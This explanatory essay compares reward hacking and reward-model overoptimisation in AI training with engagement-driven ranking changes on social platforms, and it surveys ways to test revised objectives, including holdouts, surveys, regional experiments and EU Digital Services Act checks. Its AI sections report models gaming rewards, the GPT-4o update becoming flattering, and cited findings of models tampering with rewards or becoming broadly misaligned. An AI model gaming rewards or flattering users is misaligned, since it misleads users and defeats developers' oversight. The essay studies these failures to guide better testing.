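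*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends structural changes over patches for individual behaviours. Its suggestions include giving more detailed rewards, limiting how far training can change a model, and updating the evaluator along with the model. Developers still can't assume they have found every fault, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected AI behaviour, concludes that they should not trust new objectives even after extensive testing.

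### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Chatbot developers usually collect people's judgements of responses and train a reward model to predict them, rather than writing the whole reward by hand. The 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training continues against a reward model that never changes. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could calculate the true score of any response. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies.

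The true score rose at first and then fell. When the system simply chose the best of many responses according to the proxy, the result closely followed this formula:

true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's original ones, *α* reflects the early gains, and *β* reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more judgements allowed more improvement, but a fixed proxy still eventually became misleading.

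In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether updating the reward model solves overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, they generated new responses, collected new judgements from a simulated judge, trained a new reward model and then trained the chatbot on it. In the first round, the true score became negative once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained at the end.

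This is the best experimental evidence that repeated repair can work. Each round's new judgements covered whatever the chatbot was currently writing, so they did more than block the latest fault. The researchers got the best results when they also kept all the old judgements, which may have stopped earlier faults from returning.

The chatbot itself also needed repair. The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original model. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, the chatbot overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving new judgements.

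*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains one way a model can get stuck like this. If an automatic checker wrongly accepts some incorrect answers, they earn the same reward as correct ones. A model that has learned to produce those incorrect answers already gets the full reward, so it has no incentive to change.

Wolf and colleagues used small models and a judge whose preferences were correct by definition. Real users can prefer responses that are bad for them, as the GPT-4o update showed. If people prefer flattery, more rounds of feedback will make the reward model better at predicting that preference, and the chatbot will become more flattering.

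### How far the comparison with platforms holds

On a platform, outside producers do most of the exploiting. A publisher has to notice that provocative posts do well, decide to write more of them and accept the damage to its reputation. It may also care about accuracy or dislike the new incentives, as BuzzFeed's staff did. In training, the optimiser itself finds the faults, and only the reward and any limits on training constrain it. The nearest unblocked strategy is therefore probably a greater danger in AI training than on a platform, at least when the model is capable enough to find many alternatives.

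Producers can also complain, as Peretti and the European parties did. A model that has found a loophole just gets a higher score, so its developer has to look at the outputs to find out why.

#### Speed

Some faults appear much faster in AI training than in a ranking system. Publishers needed months to adapt to Facebook's 2018 formula. A model adapts during the training run, so developers can discover a loophole before any user sees the result. *Maco-RL* reports one such case. This helps only if developers check for the right fault, and OpenAI failed to check for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

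Fast adaptation also makes it harder to meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the world change slowly between checks. Unlike a platform, which can't pause its publishers, a developer can pause a training run at any time, but it has to do so before the model has adapted too far.

#### Rollback

A platform can often restore an old weight in hours, but this doesn't undo the changes people made in response to the new one. Publishers may have hired different staff, and users may have followed different accounts. On X, these newly followed accounts may explain why turning off the algorithm did not reverse its political effects.

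Changing an AI model's reward has no effect until the developer trains the model again. However, the developer can save a complete copy of the model before each change and restore it exactly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An old copy lacks any useful abilities the model has gained since, which is why OpenAI went back only one version.

#### Persistence through training data

Rollback also doesn't fully remove a fault if it has entered the data for later models. OpenAI's goblins reached GPT-5.5 this way. Recommenders have a similar problem because they learn from what users did under earlier rankings. This may be why the effects of the celebrities' bedtime campaign outlasted the boost.

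A recommender's old data describe how people responded to a ranking, and data on new behaviour can gradually replace them, whereas a chatbot's old outputs can become examples for the next model to imitate. A learned fault may also change form. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites experiments in which models that had learned to exploit one reward went on to tamper with rewards or became misaligned in broader ways. A developer who filtered the data only for the original exploit could miss these later faults.

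## How a revised objective can be tested before and after launch

A saved copy of a model or an old set of weights is useful only if the company notices that the new version is worse. Short A/B tests often fail to show this. The flattering version of GPT-4o did better in OpenAI's test, and Facebook's one-month results did not show that removing quality terms would eventually reduce activity.

### Long holdouts

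Effects on viewers can keep growing for months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook experiment in which a partly chronological feed had cut time on the site by 3% after ten days, and the loss was still growing when the experiment ended. In the 2020 election experiment, a similar feed cut it by an average of 20% over three months. (The 2020 participants were unusually heavy users, so the longer test may not explain the whole difference.)

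Holdouts are most valuable for quality signals, because the early effect can be the opposite of the long-term one. The workshop's participants generally believed that many of these signals increase long-term retention (how many users keep coming back). But the public evidence comes mainly from two cases, Facebook's two-year holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos.

Facebook also used a holdout to check whether MSI had achieved its publicly stated purpose. In 2018, it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. If the sample was evenly split, the survey would probably have detected an average difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably tiny. In another holdout test, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction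 by 0.5%.

An average can hide a concentrated harm, since a 1% change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Engineers also have to maintain the old system for the holdout group, whose users go without any real improvements. Holdouts also miss most of the harm that comes from producers changing what they make.

### Surveys that check the metric

A platform can show people random posts from their feeds, ask whether each was worth their time, and compare the answers with the posts' scores. If high-scoring posts get worse answers after a launch, the metric has drifted away from what users value. Random sampling matters because a small fraction of users produces most of the engagement.

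This works best if the platform keeps some survey questions out of the ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already predicted survey answers, and when a ranking raises the predicted answers, part of the increase may come from the model's errors. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

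The wording of a survey question also matters. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and several participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the match is not independent evidence that those measures were right.

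Narrow questions are more useful than broad ones. A Facebook document described general measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." But a 2020 Instagram comparison with a holdout found that recent changes had made the bullying that people reported less severe, though no less common. Surveys can reveal viewing that users regret, but they will miss harms that users enjoy or that affect other people.

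### Signals other than engagement

Some signals have reduced harm in tests. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2022, Facebook added a prediction of dislike, trained on small acts such as clicking the X in a post's corner. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, and "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

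The effect on retention is less certain. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. The table gives the main changes, measured in standard deviations. A negative number in the last column means people reported worse experiences on the platforms.

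| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five, pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| More constructive posts, fewer toxic ones | −0.042 | No significant fall |
| Added news from credible sources | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |

In the pooled result, the gap between the parties on a 100-degree scale of warmth fell by 1.5 degrees. With ten main outcomes, one could pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. However, the earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar fall of 2.1 degrees, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

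Engagement changed little. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A platform that measured only polarisation and time spent would have missed the decline in users' experience. The added news was originally meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not.

The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and just 3,739 people answered the final survey. It also couldn't show how publishers would respond if a whole platform adopted one of these rankings. The researchers expect that response to increase the benefit, but publishers might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifiers score as constructive.

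### Testing changes together

Cunningham and colleagues report that finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a few of the possible combinations. A less demanding method is to test the finished version along with copies that each lack one change. For ten changes, this takes twelve versions, including the old one. Instagram gave each version in its experiments 3% of traffic, and at that rate the test would use 36% of users.

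For a chatbot, each version may need its own training run, so a developer might have to remove changes in groups. In the earlier invented example of a flawed business plan, removing either the thumbs-up signal or the extra weight on tone would have ranked the candid response first again. The test would have shown that both changes contributed to the problem, but only if the developer scored candour separately.

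Detecting an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many users as detecting an equally large effect of one change.

### Limits on each signal

Limiting how much one signal can add to a post's score protects against extreme scores and some kinds of gaming. Capping scores would have made Facebook's demotions effective on its most viral posts. Some platforms already cap or normalise signals from controls such as blocking and reporting, because people use them strategically to push down other users' posts.

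In the business-plan example, capping the thumbs-up signal at 0.6 would have reduced the flattering response's score from 1.66 to 1.54, below the candid response's 1.60. But a cap also removes the differences between scores above it, and it doesn't reduce a reward for bad behaviour that is below it.

### Warnings and rollback

OpenAI has promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch. That rule might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but one case can't show how often testers' warnings are right. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed updates are harmful, and testers object to 4 of those and to 10 of the harmless ones. Ten of the 14 objections would then be false alarms.

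One way to reduce this drawback is to delay the launch after a warning until someone has tested the specific complaint. Someone outside the team whose metric would improve should decide whether the test resolves the complaint. Hands-on testing is good at catching an odd tone or obvious flattery, but it is unlikely to catch more frequent use of a rare word or a change in what publishers write six months later.

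A company that is ready to roll back a change can limit how long a known fault lasts. But a rollback can't undo every effect of the change, and it also removes any improvements released with it. If the company decides in advance what result will trigger a rollback, it will find it harder to explain that result away.

### Testing how producers adapt

Producers are the hardest group to test because a test on a small share of their audience gives them almost no reason to adapt, however long it runs. They also watch what succeeds for their competitors and may need months to hire different staff or try a new format.

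One solution is to randomise whole regions. A platform could pair regions with similar audiences and past trends, then give the new ranking to everyone in one randomly chosen region of each pair. Local publishers there would face nearly the same incentives as under a full launch. After six months or more, researchers could compare what publishers in the two groups produced, as well as what users clicked.

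The main drawback of testing by region is reduced statistical power, because the number of regions matters more than the number of people in them. Suppose changes in the share of provocative posts that are unrelated to the ranking have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across regions. A test with 10 regions would reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. With 40 regions it could detect about 4.5, and with 200 about 2. National publishers would also weaken the comparison because they serve the same articles to both groups. And if the ranking is harmful, the platform will have exposed entire regions to it.

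The alternative is to randomise groups of producers, such as all the news pages in a city. The platform applies the new formula to their posts for every viewer and leaves other groups on the old one. This gives the chosen producers a strong incentive to adapt to it, but their posts compete with everyone else's. If their reach rises by 10% and that of an equally large control group falls by 10%, the comparison shows a 22% advantage, although a full launch might leave total reach unchanged. Researchers could better estimate how much of the gain comes from displacing competitors if the platform changed the formula for a quarter of producers in some regions and three-quarters in others.

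### Checks required by European law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. Article 34 also requires an assessment "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. A change as large as Facebook's in 2018 would probably qualify, but a new weight in an existing formula might not count as a functionality.

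The clearest use of this duty so far concerned a rewards scheme, not a ranking change. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) explains that TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. The Commission enforced the duty quickly, but only after the launch. It opened proceedings on April 22 and warned that it might suspend the scheme, and TikTok suspended it two days later. The permanent withdrawal became legally binding 105 days after the case opened.

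X's recommender is a more direct test. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of the chatbot Grok before adding its features to the platform. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender, and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that the extension covers the switch to a Grok-based system. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. As of early December 2026, the Grok investigation had no outcome yet.

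#### What platforms offer as evidence

In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's recommender can harm people by repeatedly showing them videos about subjects such as sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The finding covers both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's evidence doesn't match its main safeguard. The safeguard is meant to break up runs of similar videos that don't violate TikTok's rules, but TikTok supported its estimate of the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that do. Those figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth sad video in a row. A relevant test would measure how often such runs occur, and how long they last, with and without the safeguard.

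The Commission had made a similar criticism in February, when it found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). A TikTok spokesperson called those findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). All these findings are preliminary. The November one was the fifth against TikTok, and none had yet led to far-reaching consequences, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

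The law also requires independent audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* judged that the first assessments and audits, from 19 platforms and search engines, fell far short of their potential. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two civil-society groups, found no substantive progress in how the November 2025 reports dealt with risks to elections and public debate, which platforms still attributed mainly to bad actors. An assessment focused on bad actors could easily overlook an ordinary newspaper or party that becomes more provocative because the ranking rewards provocation.

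#### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can already run some tests without a platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept the posts a platform sends, rescore them and display them in a different order. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used this method, but it doesn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media.

Researchers need large collections of public posts to gather evidence on producers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to data. X then agreed to provide public data for free and to stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. The Commission gave X six months from July to make the changes, followed by an independent audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services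 Act*, 2026). The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had considered the plan insufficient, largely because of its audit measures.

Even complete data on posts won't show when a platform changed its ranking, so Talaga and colleagues had to infer the dates of Facebook's changes from sudden drops in reactions to news. A public record of when each major change took effect, and in which countries, would make such studies much more reliable without revealing the ranking formula.
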